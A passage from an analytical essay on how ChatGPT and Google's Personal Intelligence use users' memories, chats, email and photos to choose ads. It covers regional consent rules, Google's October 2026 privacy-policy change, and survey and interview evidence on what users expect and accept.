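| European Economic Area and Switzerland | Week of August 24, 2026 | Not at first, and later only if the user consents |

Before the American launch, Search Engine Land's *A preview of ChatGPT’s ad controls just surfaced* inferred from a leaked settings panel that personalization would be opt-in. But when the test began, OpenAI announced that it was matching ads to users' past chats and that they could change this in their settings, which amounts to an opt-out.

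OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the United Kingdom, makes consent the legal basis for personalized ads. People who refuse can choose generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, or the ad-free option, which has lower limits. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" for generic ads, a legal basis that does not require consent. When ChatGPT's ads arrived in Europe, it was unclear how regulators would approach ads in chatbots, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

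OpenAI further delayed personalized ads in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. On August 15, it emailed users there that ads would not be personalized at first, and that it would ask each user to choose before that changed, according to PPC Land. In late October, OpenAI's help page still listed personalized ads as "not initially available" in those countries.

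Some coverage left out where these rules applied. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* at the end of August that memory did not yet affect the ads and that users would get a choice before it did. Her description closely follows the European email but does not fit the United States, where past chats had been influencing ads since February. In *ChatGPT-Werbung*, Cornelißen (2026) corrected reports that OpenAI does not use chat histories for ads in Europe. Those reports are right about generic ads, but the policy expressly provides for using past chats once a user consents to personalized ads.

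Unless users change their settings, ChatGPT can use what it remembers about an American's rent to choose ads, but not what it remembers about a German's. OpenAI already runs ads without memory in Europe, though that doesn't show it could earn as much that way.

### Do the ads influence the answers?

OpenAI's most prominent promise is "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that answers should be driven by what is "objectively useful, never by advertising". OpenAI says that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. By default, the model cannot see the ad below its answer.

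There is one exception, which the user controls. If a user shares an ad with ChatGPT and asks about it, ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats if the user has left chat history on. Viewing, hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to memory.

The promise rules out sponsored answers, such as a lender paying OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend its loans. Researchers have tested such answers in experiments. Advertising could still influence answers indirectly if OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep people talking or to steer them toward subjects that attract ads. OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, citing The Information, described signs that engagement metrics were already taking precedence in the later stages of training before the ads began. Those reports rest on unnamed insiders and do not show that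 advertising was the motive.

Outsiders can check part of the promise by giving two accounts the same history and questions, leaving ads on in one, choosing Ads-Free in the other, and comparing the answers. They might find that ChatGPT mentions more brands in the account with ads. They would need to repeat the test many times because ChatGPT's wording varies between attempts, and they would miss any change that OpenAI made to the model for everyone. Asking ChatGPT is not a reliable substitute. When AdExchanger's reporter asked it about ads, OpenAI said that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

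*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* gave figures from what appears to be the same audit. The researchers set up accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, regardless of race. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, or by about 18% for an extra $10,000.

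The audit's results mean that someone like the user in the job-loss example may see more ads than a richer person who asks the same questions. The audit does not establish that OpenAI targets poorer people deliberately, and the pattern could have come from location or from how advertisers bid.

Even if answer independence holds, it does not settle whether memory should be used to choose the ads. ChatGPT could give a user an excellent budget, with no influence from any lender, and the ad system could still use their arrears to show an ad for a bad loan below it. Answer independence keeps advertisers from influencing the answer, but it does not limit how the user's information is reused, which is what the objection is about. It may even make that information more valuable to advertisers, because people who trust the answers have more reason to be frank.

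### Altman's earlier remarks and Hitzig's resignation

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was once unenthusiastic about advertising. In 2024, according to The Decoder, he described as dystopian a future in which someone asks ChatGPT a question and it tells them to buy a product. He also said he liked a business model in which he paid and knew he was "not the product". In June 2025 he said that OpenAI had no current plans for ads and that letting payments affect ChatGPT's output would be a "trust-destroying moment".

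OpenAI's ads avoid what Altman called dystopian, since they appear below the answer and are labeled. His remark about not being the product is harder to reconcile with the current system. It still holds for people on the ad-free paid plans, but OpenAI now sells the attention of free users and Go subscribers to advertisers, and in the United States these users' memories help set the price unless they object.

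Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay two days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig does not think ads are wrong in themselves, and she accepts that models are expensive to run. She objects to building advertising on what users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, because of the risk of manipulation. Users created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", she wrote, partly because they believed they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda.

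The former OpenAI researcher expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she pointed to the precedent of Facebook, which made strong privacy promises and weakened them under pressure from its ad business.

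OpenAI had published its principles a few weeks earlier. Besides answer independence, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them user data. It also promised to let people turn off personalization and clear their ad data, to always offer a way to avoid ads, and to put trust ahead of revenue. It argued that ads would pay for wider access. In March it reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. These are the company's own measurements, and people who don't know that memory affects their ads can't lose trust over it.

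The principles address much of what critics fear about the present system, but not Hitzig's argument about incentives, because the company that made the promises can also change them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* made the similar point that such a statement is not binding.

The record since February gives her argument some support. OpenAI has allowed some health and finance advertisers, narrowed its wording on sensitive topics and begun matching advertisers' customer lists, after initially giving them almost no targeting tools. None of these changes clearly breaks its published principles. But in those principles OpenAI promised only to let users turn personalization off, not to keep memory out of ad selection, so it could use memory much more heavily without breaking them.

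Meta excluded conversations from before its policy took effect, but OpenAI's rules for ads set no such cutoff. An American who confided in ChatGPT in 2025, when Altman was saying he had no current plans for ads, may now see ads based partly on those chats.

As alternatives, Hitzig proposed using revenue from business customers to subsidize other users, giving independent bodies real power over how companies use user data, and letting users control their data through cooperatives. The subsidy would reduce the need for ads. The independent bodies would address her worry about incentives most directly, since OpenAI could no longer loosen the rules on its own.

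## Google Personal Intelligence: from email and photos to inferences and ads

In June 2017, Google promised that the content of consumer Gmail accounts "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization". Until then it had scanned free accounts to choose ads, which brought lawsuits and steady criticism, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole*. Gmail still carried ads afterwards, but Google chose them using other data, such as searches and YouTube activity. The company repeated the promise at its developer conference in May 2021, this time also naming Photos and Drive, its file storage service, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026).

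Personal Intelligence, which Google launched in January 2026, gives the company a new reason to read the same inboxes. It lets Google's Gemini assistant app and AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, draw on a user's connected apps. Someone can ask for their car's tire size, for instance, and get the answer from an old email. Meta AI and ChatGPT learn about people mostly from what they type, but an inbox holds years of receipts, bookings and letters, many of which other people wrote.

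The feature began with paying subscribers in the United States and reached all American users in March. Google opened it to Gemini subscribers worldwide in April and brought it to AI Mode in more countries in May.

From the start, Google would not rule out ads. Before the policy changed, Jared Newman reported in Fast Company Middle East that Google was not using a new AI feature with access to email for ads, but would not guarantee that this would last. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told him that new features often give companies new ways to collect or misuse personal data. "It's unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company," she said, because ordinary users could not tell how their emails might be linked to ad targeting. Newman replied, in effect, that Google's privacy policy at least plainly ruled out using emails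 this way, and he suggested watching whether that wording changed.

In March, Google said that people who connected their apps would see no ads in AI Mode for now, but that it expected to show them ads eventually. By October, it was testing these ads. Dobler (2026) reported on October 17 in *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos* that the test ads used cues from Gmail, Calendar and Photos.

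### What changed in the policy on October 16

The sentence Newman was watching had changed the day before Dobler's report. The anoni.net community's *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) compared the October 1 and October 16 versions of the policy using Google's archive.

| | October 1 | October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Content from Drive, Gmail and Photos | No personalized ads based on it | No personalized ads based on it, "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to another Google service with personalized ads |
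| Access by AI products | No such sentence | Users may let Search or Gemini Apps access the data, and Search may process some of it to personalize content, including ads |
| What personalized ads draw on | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |

Google had also revised the policy on October 1, replacing a version from May 26, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), but it did not change the unqualified promise then. It added the exception two weeks later. The first press report, Sood's *Google makes a privacy policy exception* (2026), appeared a week after that.

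Under Google's new text, both Search and the Gemini app may read the data, but only Search may use it for ads. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, likewise found that the Gemini app can keep reading a user's email without affecting their ads. Some coverage missed this difference. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, warned that anything people share with Gemini or AI Mode becomes available for personalizing ads, which is too broad a claim for Gemini.

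Ghedin also called the wording vague, "probably on purpose", and he has a point. Both products offer Personal Intelligence under the same name. A user can ask either one the same question about the same email, but it could affect an ad only in AI Mode. Google told the Japanese working group that it does not use chatbot conversations to target ads. That fits the new policy only if AI Mode counts as a search engine and not as a chatbot, a distinction many of its users would struggle to make.

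### A hotel booking on its way to an ad

Google illustrates the new sentence with a hotel booking. Suppose a woman books a weekend away. The hotel emails her a confirmation that lists its address, the dates, the price and the guests, two adults and a child. She has connected Gmail and Photos to Search. A few weeks later, she asks AI Mode where to eat on her trip.

The system looks for relevant emails and photos and finds her hotel confirmation, her flight itinerary and some restaurant reservations from earlier trips. It condenses them into something like "Staying near the harbor, May 7–9, with a child, likes seafood", which the model uses to suggest places within walking distance of the hotel. The address came from the confirmation, but her taste for seafood is an inference from two old reservations, and it could be wrong if her husband chose both restaurants.

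Up to this point, Google has used the email only to answer her question. But Search may also use the summary to choose ads, so an ad for a seafood restaurant near the harbor might appear beside the answer. Google's wording permits this use, but the company has not explained how a summary enters the ad auction.

The restaurant's ad is close to a contextual ad. She asked about restaurants, and she might have seen the same ad if she had typed the hotel's name herself. It would be different if an ad for a family car appeared a month later in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, because the booking mentioned a child. It is unclear how widely Google can use inferences from email across its products. More generally, Google does use activity in one product to target ads in another. In the Swiss edition of its policy from before the change, it gives the example of someone who searches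 for mountain bikes and then sees ads for sports equipment on YouTube.

### Does it matter that Google uses summaries and not the inbox?

Google says it won't base ads "directly" on anyone's Gmail inbox or Photos library. On its help page for Search, it adds that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, and that this "same info may be used to show you ads".

This distinction has some substance. Before 2017, Google scanned free accounts for advertising. Now an email can inform ads only if Search has first used it for something else. If Search reads the inbox only when a question requires it, a person with 20,000 emails who asks about one trip might expose a few dozen of them. Advertisers get no access to the inbox, the photos or the user's name.

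The word "excerpts" weakens the distinction, however, because an excerpt is part of the email. Google says, in explaining how it trains its models, that when an email is brief or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". It doesn't say this about ads, but if the ad system receives the same summaries, it could receive the whole of a short email, such as a landlord's message reading "You owe $2,900, please pay by Friday".

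Contextual integrity fairly clearly counts against using inferences from the landlord's email to target ads. The landlord wrote to collect the rent. Tenants often show such letters to someone helping them with a budget, and letting Search read the email for that purpose is similar. But if a budget adviser gave notes on the letter to a colleague who sells advertising, the tenant would have much the same complaint as if the adviser had handed over the letter itself. The notes contain a different type of information, but in both cases information has gone to a new recipient on terms the tenant didn't set.

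The inferences Google draws from an email may be worth more to advertisers than the email itself. MindLounge argues that advertising never really needed the emails, since what sells is the conclusion that someone is planning a move, expecting a baby or looking for a job. Inferences are also harder for users to check. Users can open an email and read it, but according to MindLounge, nobody outside Google knows which inferences the company stores or for how long. If a friend forwarded a landlord's message about overdue rent to ask for advice, Search might wrongly infer that the user was behind on rent.

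The distinction therefore limits how much of an inbox can influence ads, but a user who connected Gmail for better answers would object to any of it being used for advertising.

It also does nothing for the landlord, the friend and anyone else who appears in the inbox or photos, none of whom connected anything. People generally accept that someone who receives a letter may ask for help with it, but it is harder to find a norm that lets the recipient release it for advertising on the sender's behalf.

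### Which inferences Google bars from ads

Google bars personalized ads based on sensitive categories such as health, religion, race and sexual orientation. Those examples don't include finances, but Google's separate rules for advertisers forbid targeting people by negative financial status. This gives the user in the job-loss example more protection than Meta's list of excluded topics does. A lender should not be able to target them with a loan ad because of the landlord's email.

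The same email could still produce other labels, such as "likely to move soon." Google sells advertisers audiences based on life events like this. A moving company's ad might be useful to someone who has decided to find a cheaper apartment, but someone trying hard to keep their home would find it an unpleasant sign of what the system had concluded. Whether Google's rules on financial status cover such an inference depends on how Google distinguishes a person's finances from their consequences.

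Another limit, according to MindLounge, is that a ban on targeting by religion or health restricts how Google uses an inference but does not stop a model from making it. Research has found that models can infer such traits from ordinary data. AI Mode might need to infer an illness to give a good answer about a trip for medical treatment. The ban then depends on Google keeping that inference out of the ad system while letting through related facts, such as the trip's dates and neighborhood.

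### What connecting an app allows

A user connects Gmail and Photos separately, but connecting either one gives every Search service access to it. These services are Google Search (including AI Mode and Discover), Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Someone who wants AI Mode to help with a trip cannot connect Gmail to AI Mode alone.

Besides using the connected apps for answers and ads, Google may train its generative AI models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search draws from them. Human reviewers, including outside contractors, see a subset of the data, although Google says it first takes steps such as detaching the material from the user's account. Google warns people not to connect apps that contain confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, though many inboxes contain such information.

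In an early version of its help page, Google described the Workspace connection as "starting with Gmail" and later including other apps such as Calendar and Drive, so someone who clicked the button for Gmail was agreeing in advance to apps that Search could not yet read. The new privacy policy mentions Drive, but users could not connect it when the anoni.net community checked on November 1.

Disconnecting an app stops Search from reading it but does not delete what Search has already saved. That material stays in Search Services History, even if the user deletes the original email. Shah found that users who disconnect see a prompt warning that Google can still use existing data for ads. To remove that data, they have to delete it on the history page. For the woman with the hotel booking, disconnecting Gmail after her vacation would not by itself remove "with a child, likes seafood".

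A less drastic choice is to leave the apps connected and turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's page for ad settings. TechSpot notes that the AI features may then continue to use the apps. This setting resembles ChatGPT's switch for personalized ads, but people who are happy to see ads based on their searches and not on their email can't use it to turn off only the latter.

Personal Intelligence is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, so the exception has no practical effect there. On October 25, MindLounge checked a paid account in Poland and found neither Gmail nor Photos among the apps it could connect. Google has not explained the exclusions, though European law restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data across their services. The feature is available in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and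 Malaysia, although users cannot connect Photos in every supported location.

### Did people who connected their apps agree to ads?

Google's main defense is that connecting apps is "entirely opt-in". This is true, since users have to connect their apps themselves, and only signed-in adults with a personal account can do so. It is a better starting point than Meta's policy, which users cannot refuse, or ChatGPT's default in the US, which they have to find and switch off. Google also says that ads will continue to reflect the question, the answer and the user's interests, which suggests that email will have only a small influence on them.

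But people who opt in are choosing a search engine that can find their hotel booking. The policy turns that choice into permission for ads by saying that users "choose to make data from these services available" to a service that supports personalized ads. They don't have to agree to the ads separately. Sood observes that people who are comfortable with Google using their information to answer a question might not want it used to choose their ads. Shah goes further and writes that the ad clause "isn't something most people would've agreed to if Google had actually asked". He cites no survey to support this, and the poll in his article has only three votes.

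Google can point out that anyone who connects Gmail today could first read on its public help page that summaries of their email may influence ads, and decide not to connect it. This is weak consent, because few people read help pages beforehand.

That reply doesn't work for people who connected before October 16. When the feature was new and only paying Americans could use it in AI Mode, Google warned them on its help page about AI training and human review in some detail, but did not mention ads. Its privacy policy said that Google did not use Gmail content for personalized ads. The most careful users, who checked both, therefore had the best reason to believe that connecting their apps would not affect the ads they saw. But The Verge reported in October that the exception also covers people who had already connected their apps, so they may now see ads based on their email and photos.

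Anyone who followed Google's announcements could have known from March that ads would probably come, but a remark about future plans is a weak basis for consent when the policy in force rules out those plans. Disconnecting is only a partial remedy for users who dislike the ads, because it leaves their saved history in place, including what Search derived from email while the old promise still applied. Google does not appear to have set a cutoff like Meta's, which excluded conversations from before its change.

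In its policy from before the change, Google made two further promises. First, it promised to ask for consent before using information for a purpose the policy doesn't cover. This protects users less than it seems to, because Google writes the policy and can add a purpose to it, as it did on October 16. Second, it promised not to reduce users' rights under the policy "without your explicit consent". If the old sentence about Gmail gave users a right, Google reduced that right for everyone who had already connected, and needed their explicit consent. Google could argue that the sentence only described its practice, or that users consented when they clicked "Connect". The second argument would require treating a click in February as consent to a sentence that dates from October.

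When a user connects Gmail, Google could ask separately, with "no" as the default, whether they also want their email to influence ads. It could ask people who connected before October the same question, and keep their email and everything derived from it out of the ad system until they answer. OpenAI already asks British users for consent before memory can influence their ads in ChatGPT. Google would probably lose some data this way, because some users whose consent it now assumes would refuse.

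## What users expect and accept: surveys and vignette studies

How many users would refuse depends partly on what people expect of an assistant. To "expect" something of a company can mean to predict what it will do, or to hold a standard for what it may rightly do. A manager who expects her staff to be on time, in the second sense, may still predict that half of them will be late.

A user who is behind on rent can joke to a friend that loan ads will soon follow, and still be angry when they do. An "expectation" can be a prediction of what a company will do or a standard for what it should do. Christy Harris of Meta was talking about predictions when she argued that people already assumed their chats influenced their ads. Critics of reuse mostly mean the standard, and the "reasonable expectation of privacy" in American law draws on both.

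In June 2026, the polling service Pollfish told 150 American adults that ads were starting to appear in AI assistants and asked for their reaction. According to Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), 14% gave resigned answers such as "It was only a matter of time", while 9% mentioned getting a free program in return. The resigned respondents may have predicted the ads, but they haven't agreed to them.

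### How 300 ChatGPT users judged the sharing of their chats

Researchers often use vignettes, short scenarios whose details vary at random, to find out which details of an information flow matter to people. The method predates assistant memory. In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues used contextual integrity to study norms for smart home devices, when a common worry about smart speakers was that they were always listening. People who type to a chatbot know that it receives every word, so the question is what happens to those words afterwards.

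Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Each participant read 30 vignettes in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that this was an appropriate use of their data. The vignettes varied in seven details.

| Detail | Some of the options | Effect on the rating |
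|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Hospital, big tech company, insurer, university researcher | None detected |
| Recipient's location | United States, European Union, China | None detected |
| Purpose | Improving AI, fighting terrorism, personalizing advertising | None detected |
| Conversations shared | All of them, or only those about work, relationships or health | None detected |
| Notice | Asked for consent, informed, or not informed | 4.2 points lower if not informed |
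| Anonymization | Anonymized or not | 1.4 points lower if not |
| Identifying details | Removed or left in | 2.0 points lower if left in |

The average rating was 37.6, well below the neutral 50. By the study's estimates, a tech company using chats to personalize ads would score about 42 with every safeguard and 34 with none. Safeguards affected ratings more than the recipient did, but their effect was small, and they did not make the sharing acceptable to the average participant.

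Tran and colleagues suggest that people object to their chats being shared with anyone, and that with an unfamiliar technology they fall back on rules they know from elsewhere, such as asking first and removing names. But the estimates are stronger evidence for telling people than for asking them. Participants rated scenarios in which someone had merely informed them just 0.4 points lower than those in which someone had asked for consent. On that evidence, Meta, which notified its users without offering a choice, would score nearly as well as a company that asked, though both would score below neutral.

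Hurried reading may also explain the missing effects. Someone rushing through 30 similar vignettes could easily miss whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurer, because the first sentence of each vignette combined the recipient, location and purpose, whereas each safeguard had its own short sentence at the end. In a pilot, requiring people to spend at least five seconds on each vignette noticeably lengthened the survey, so some had been answering faster than that. The researchers then dropped the requirement.

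The same participants did distinguish between uses when asked about them one at a time. On average, they were fairly willing to give chatbots their chat history for more personalized answers (62.9 out of 100). They were close to neutral about using it to improve search results (47.7) or product recommendations (46.9), and clearly unwilling to have it affect content moderation on their social media (32.6) or the popularity of their posts there (26.6). Willingness fell as the use moved away from the help the person had asked for, which is roughly what contextual integrity predicts.

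Respondents were even less willing to let a chatbot read their email. Willingness averaged 16.6 when the reward was more personalized answers and 24.7 when it was a subscription worth $200 a month. Google asks users for this kind of access for Personal Intelligence.

The study also bears on the two meanings of "expect". Participants tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, with an average agreement of 40.0. If predictions settled what people accept, the doubters should have been noticeably more relaxed about sharing. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the study's public data, reports that general attitudes, including this belief about privacy, only weakly predict the ratings. (It also describes the recipient and purpose as especially important, which contradicts the original analysis.)

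### What people say when they learn what an assistant remembers

Harris's argument assumes that people have a fairly accurate picture of what companies do with their chats. *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction as *Relational Gains, Privacy Strains*, reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds about its memory. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them, a reaction the researchers call a negative expectancy violation.

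The interviewees did not oppose memory itself and thought it could help build a relationship, as human memory does. They saw ChatGPT's memory as more detailed and accurate than a person's, and as emotionless and unable to forget. They wanted to see and control more of it. Twenty interviews are too few to show how many users are surprised by what ChatGPT stores, but people who underestimate what an assistant stores will have trouble predicting how a company will reuse it.

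*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, September 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled American adults about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study found that people consider two recipients when they judge the same disclosure, the helper in the conversation and the company that stores it. Six participants thought mainly of the helper, which needs the facts and doesn't judge, and found it easier to talk to than people. Three thought mainly of the company and told the assistant less than they would tell someone they trusted.

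This idea helps explain why surveys seem to contradict each other. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents, as long as the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents still preferred the AI if a technology company would receive the images. The recipient mattered to them, contrary to what the ChatGPT vignettes suggest.

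Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disability again. But assistants also brought up remembered details where participants didn't want them. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant kept getting unrequested warnings about disability benefits.

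Two participants judged such reminders by whether they were relevant to the task, and one of them also wanted the assistant to explain where the information came from. Many people would find a loan ad below a list of cheap dinners irrelevant to the task, and the ad would also have to explain where its information came from to satisfy that participant. Five participants said they would more readily accept a company's further use of their information if it was not tied to their identity and served a shared purpose, such as research, and neither is true of an ad picked for one person because of their debts.

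One participant wondered, without evidence, whether the company behind an assistant had rejected their internship application after looking at what they had told the assistant about their struggles. Most participants were experienced with technology. Two of the three who focused on the company were among the lightest users, so their caution may partly reflect how little they had used assistants.

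Some people share more with one AI assistant than with another. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study, users of AI companions reported sharing more as they grew closer to a companion that remembered them. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, calling it a "very intelligent box".

### National polls on ads in assistants

Polls reach more people than interviews but ask less detailed questions, and many of their sponsors have something to sell. The largest, by The Harris Poll, was for eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus and profits if people dislike ads. *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* comes from Zappi, a consumer-research company. Johnson (2026), in *I’m one of America’s top pollsters and I’ve got a warning*, reports results from Outward Intelligence, the firm Johnson runs, without giving a sample size. The poll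 in Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* predates ChatGPT's ads by about two weeks. EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing* gives that poll's sample. YouGov surveyed people in Britain. The pollsters' published summaries mostly paraphrase the questions, so the third column does too.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answers |
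|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, January 2026 | 1,085 US adults | Would ads affect trust in AI results, or make shopping simpler? | 63% would trust results less; 36% expected simpler shopping |
| Johnson, February 2026 | US adults | How do you see AI ads? | 41% intrusive; 33% depends on how personalized the targeting is; 26% helpful |
| Adblock Plus, May 2026 | 2,066 US adults | How concerned are you about assistants using conversation data to target ads? | 44% very or extremely; 28% somewhat |
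| Zappi, May 2026 | 1,000 US users of AI assistants | How would ads change your use of memory and personalization? | 27% less willing to use personalization; 25% would keep memory but opt out of ad targeting |
| YouGov, undated | British adults who had used generative AI in the past three months | Are you open to ads? | 21% yes, if the tool stays free; 45% depends how intrusive; 21% prefer a paid or limited version |

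Many people will put up with ads, but far fewer are comfortable when a survey question mentions their conversations. The Harris result is the clearest evidence of this, though the 72% who were concerned include people who were only "somewhat" concerned. Concern was nearly as common among people who don't use an ad blocker (70%) as among those who do (77%), so it isn't confined to eyeo's customers.

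Some headlines overstate the survey results. YouGov counts 66% of users as open to ads by adding the 45% who said it depends to the 21% who said yes. Adding the same 45% to the people who would rather avoid ads also gives 66%. In the other direction, EMARKETER's *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike* rests on a January survey of 1,068 American adults by Mod7 Research Strategy, in which 46% of assistant users resisted both, which is less than a majority. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes that the vast majority will accept some ads in exchange for free access, based on an unweighted poll of 409 people in its own online community.

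Zappi's poll is the most relevant because it covered memory and ads together. A quarter of respondents wanted to keep memory for help but exclude it from ad targeting, an option ChatGPT offers and Meta AI does not. A slightly larger group would pull back from personalization altogether. Zappi posed the question as a hypothetical, although ads had been running in ChatGPT for three months. It cautions that the answers show attitudes and don't predict behavior.

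### The question that surveys have not asked

No published survey appears to ask people directly whether an assistant's memory may inform ads or feeds in another of the company's products. Meta already uses conversations this way, but the evidence on what people think of it is indirect. The Harris question covers ads based on conversations but doesn't distinguish ads in the same app from ads elsewhere. The vignettes involve sharing information with recipients such as hospitals or insurers, and don't involve memory.

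The questions about product recommendations and social media come closest, but they describe chat history being used to "improve" a service, which makes the use sound helpful. They mention neither ads nor the company that would benefit. Tran and colleagues also added these questions after registering their study plan, and warn that they have not passed the same test as the planned questions.

A better study would keep the information the same, such as overdue rent, and vary where the company uses or sends it: an ad in the same conversation, an ad in a later chat, a reel in another app, or a list sent to a lender. It would include ads for a rent-relief scheme as well as a loan, since people may object more to what an ad sells than to how the company chose it. It would also ask each person whether they think the company does this and whether it should.

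### Do people trade their privacy away?

Many people use AI assistants despite the distrust and discomfort they report in surveys. About half of American adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 59% of the 5,119 adults in the same survey distrust companies on AI. In Germany, Ipsos' *Jeder vierte Nutzer fühlt sich von KI-Bots besser verstanden als von Mitmenschen* (2026) found that 57% of people use chatbots for personal matters, but only 32% of users feel comfortable sharing personal information with them. Among Tran and colleagues' participants, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances.

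Defenders of reuse can argue that people say they value privacy and then trade it away, so their behavior is a better guide to what they want. Other evidence supports them. Johnson found that only 8% of Americans would pay monthly for AI without ads, while 40% would choose a free version with ads. In Zappi's poll, 60% of free users said they would stay if ads were introduced. And although 63% of Americans told Ipsos that ads would lower their trust, OpenAI reported in March that its own measures of trust had not changed.

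Continued use is weak evidence of approval, however, because people accept or reject the whole product at once. Someone who takes a job with a two-hour commute prefers the job to having none, but that doesn't show they like the commute. The user in the job-loss example might value the budget enough to keep using an assistant that shows them loan ads, and still prefer the same assistant without the ads.

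People also can't agree to trade data they don't know they have given up. PPC Land reported that a survey by DuckDuckGo, which promotes its own private AI chat service, found that 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that companies use their conversations to train AI. One of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed did not know that assistants have memory until the interview. Users who check their settings may still not see everything. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited five assistants and found that the memory users could see revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

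Even a deliberate choice can be hard to interpret. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026) describes a pilot in which 20 classmates and friends of the researchers chose a rule for how an assistant could reuse the fact that someone had bought a desk. Ten then predicted their own rule's effect incorrectly or were unsure of it. The test was tiny and quick, with no comparison group, but the rule had only three settings for recommendations, and real privacy menus are usually more complicated.

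Defaults make users' behavior even harder to interpret. Most large assistants keep memory on unless the user turns it off, and one person in Taheri and colleagues' study reported not really noticing when an assistant saves something. An American who leaves ChatGPT's ad settings unchanged may approve of them, not care, or never have seen them.

OpenAI could help show how much users' acceptance depends on the default, because memory can influence ads by default in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. If 90% of Americans left the setting on but only 20% of British users turned it on, the default would probably explain most of the apparent American acceptance, though the two populations may differ in other ways. Neither rate appears to be public, nor does the number of people who have turned off ads in Google's settings after connecting their email.

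Some people act on their concerns. Among Germans who had moved to a paid AI service, 38% told the trade association Bitkom that better data protection was one reason, and 22% wanted to avoid ads. Adblock Plus and its sister product blocked about 25 million ads on ChatGPT between April 30 and August 17, 2026. Most of those users presumably installed a blocker because they dislike ads in general, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about memory.

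Acting on a concern also takes money or other options. A blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study told assistants very little, and explained that this was possible because they had a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes images. Someone with two months of unpaid rent is unlikely to pay for an ad-free plan, and a human financial adviser would cost more. They could use a different free assistant, as 17% of free users in Zappi's poll said they would if ads arrived, but they would start without their saved history.

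These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. Some people understand the exchange fairly well and don't mind. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants, who had worked in software for 15 years, said, "I've thought about it, but I don't really care". *Beyond the Hype* (2025), an interview study of assistant users, treats such acceptance as the result of weighing disclosure against personalization, and it would be condescending to assume that these people are all confused. Their view is a good reason to offer memory-based ads to those who want them, but it doesn't show that everyone who left a setting unchanged has made the same choice.

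### Why a majority would not settle the matter

Better polls would still have limits, because people's expectations change as a practice spreads. Forrester says people tolerate ads in ChatGPT partly because Google trained them to expect free search. In Zappi's poll, 42% of adults under 35 said ads in AI assistants would seem more trustworthy than search ads, more than three times the rate among those aged 55 to 75. If Ipsos repeats its question in 2030 and finds that only 40% would trust the answers less, people may have learned that the ads are harmless, or they may just have got used to them. The percentage alone wouldn't show which, and Diamantis sees this as the weakness of relying on norms at all.

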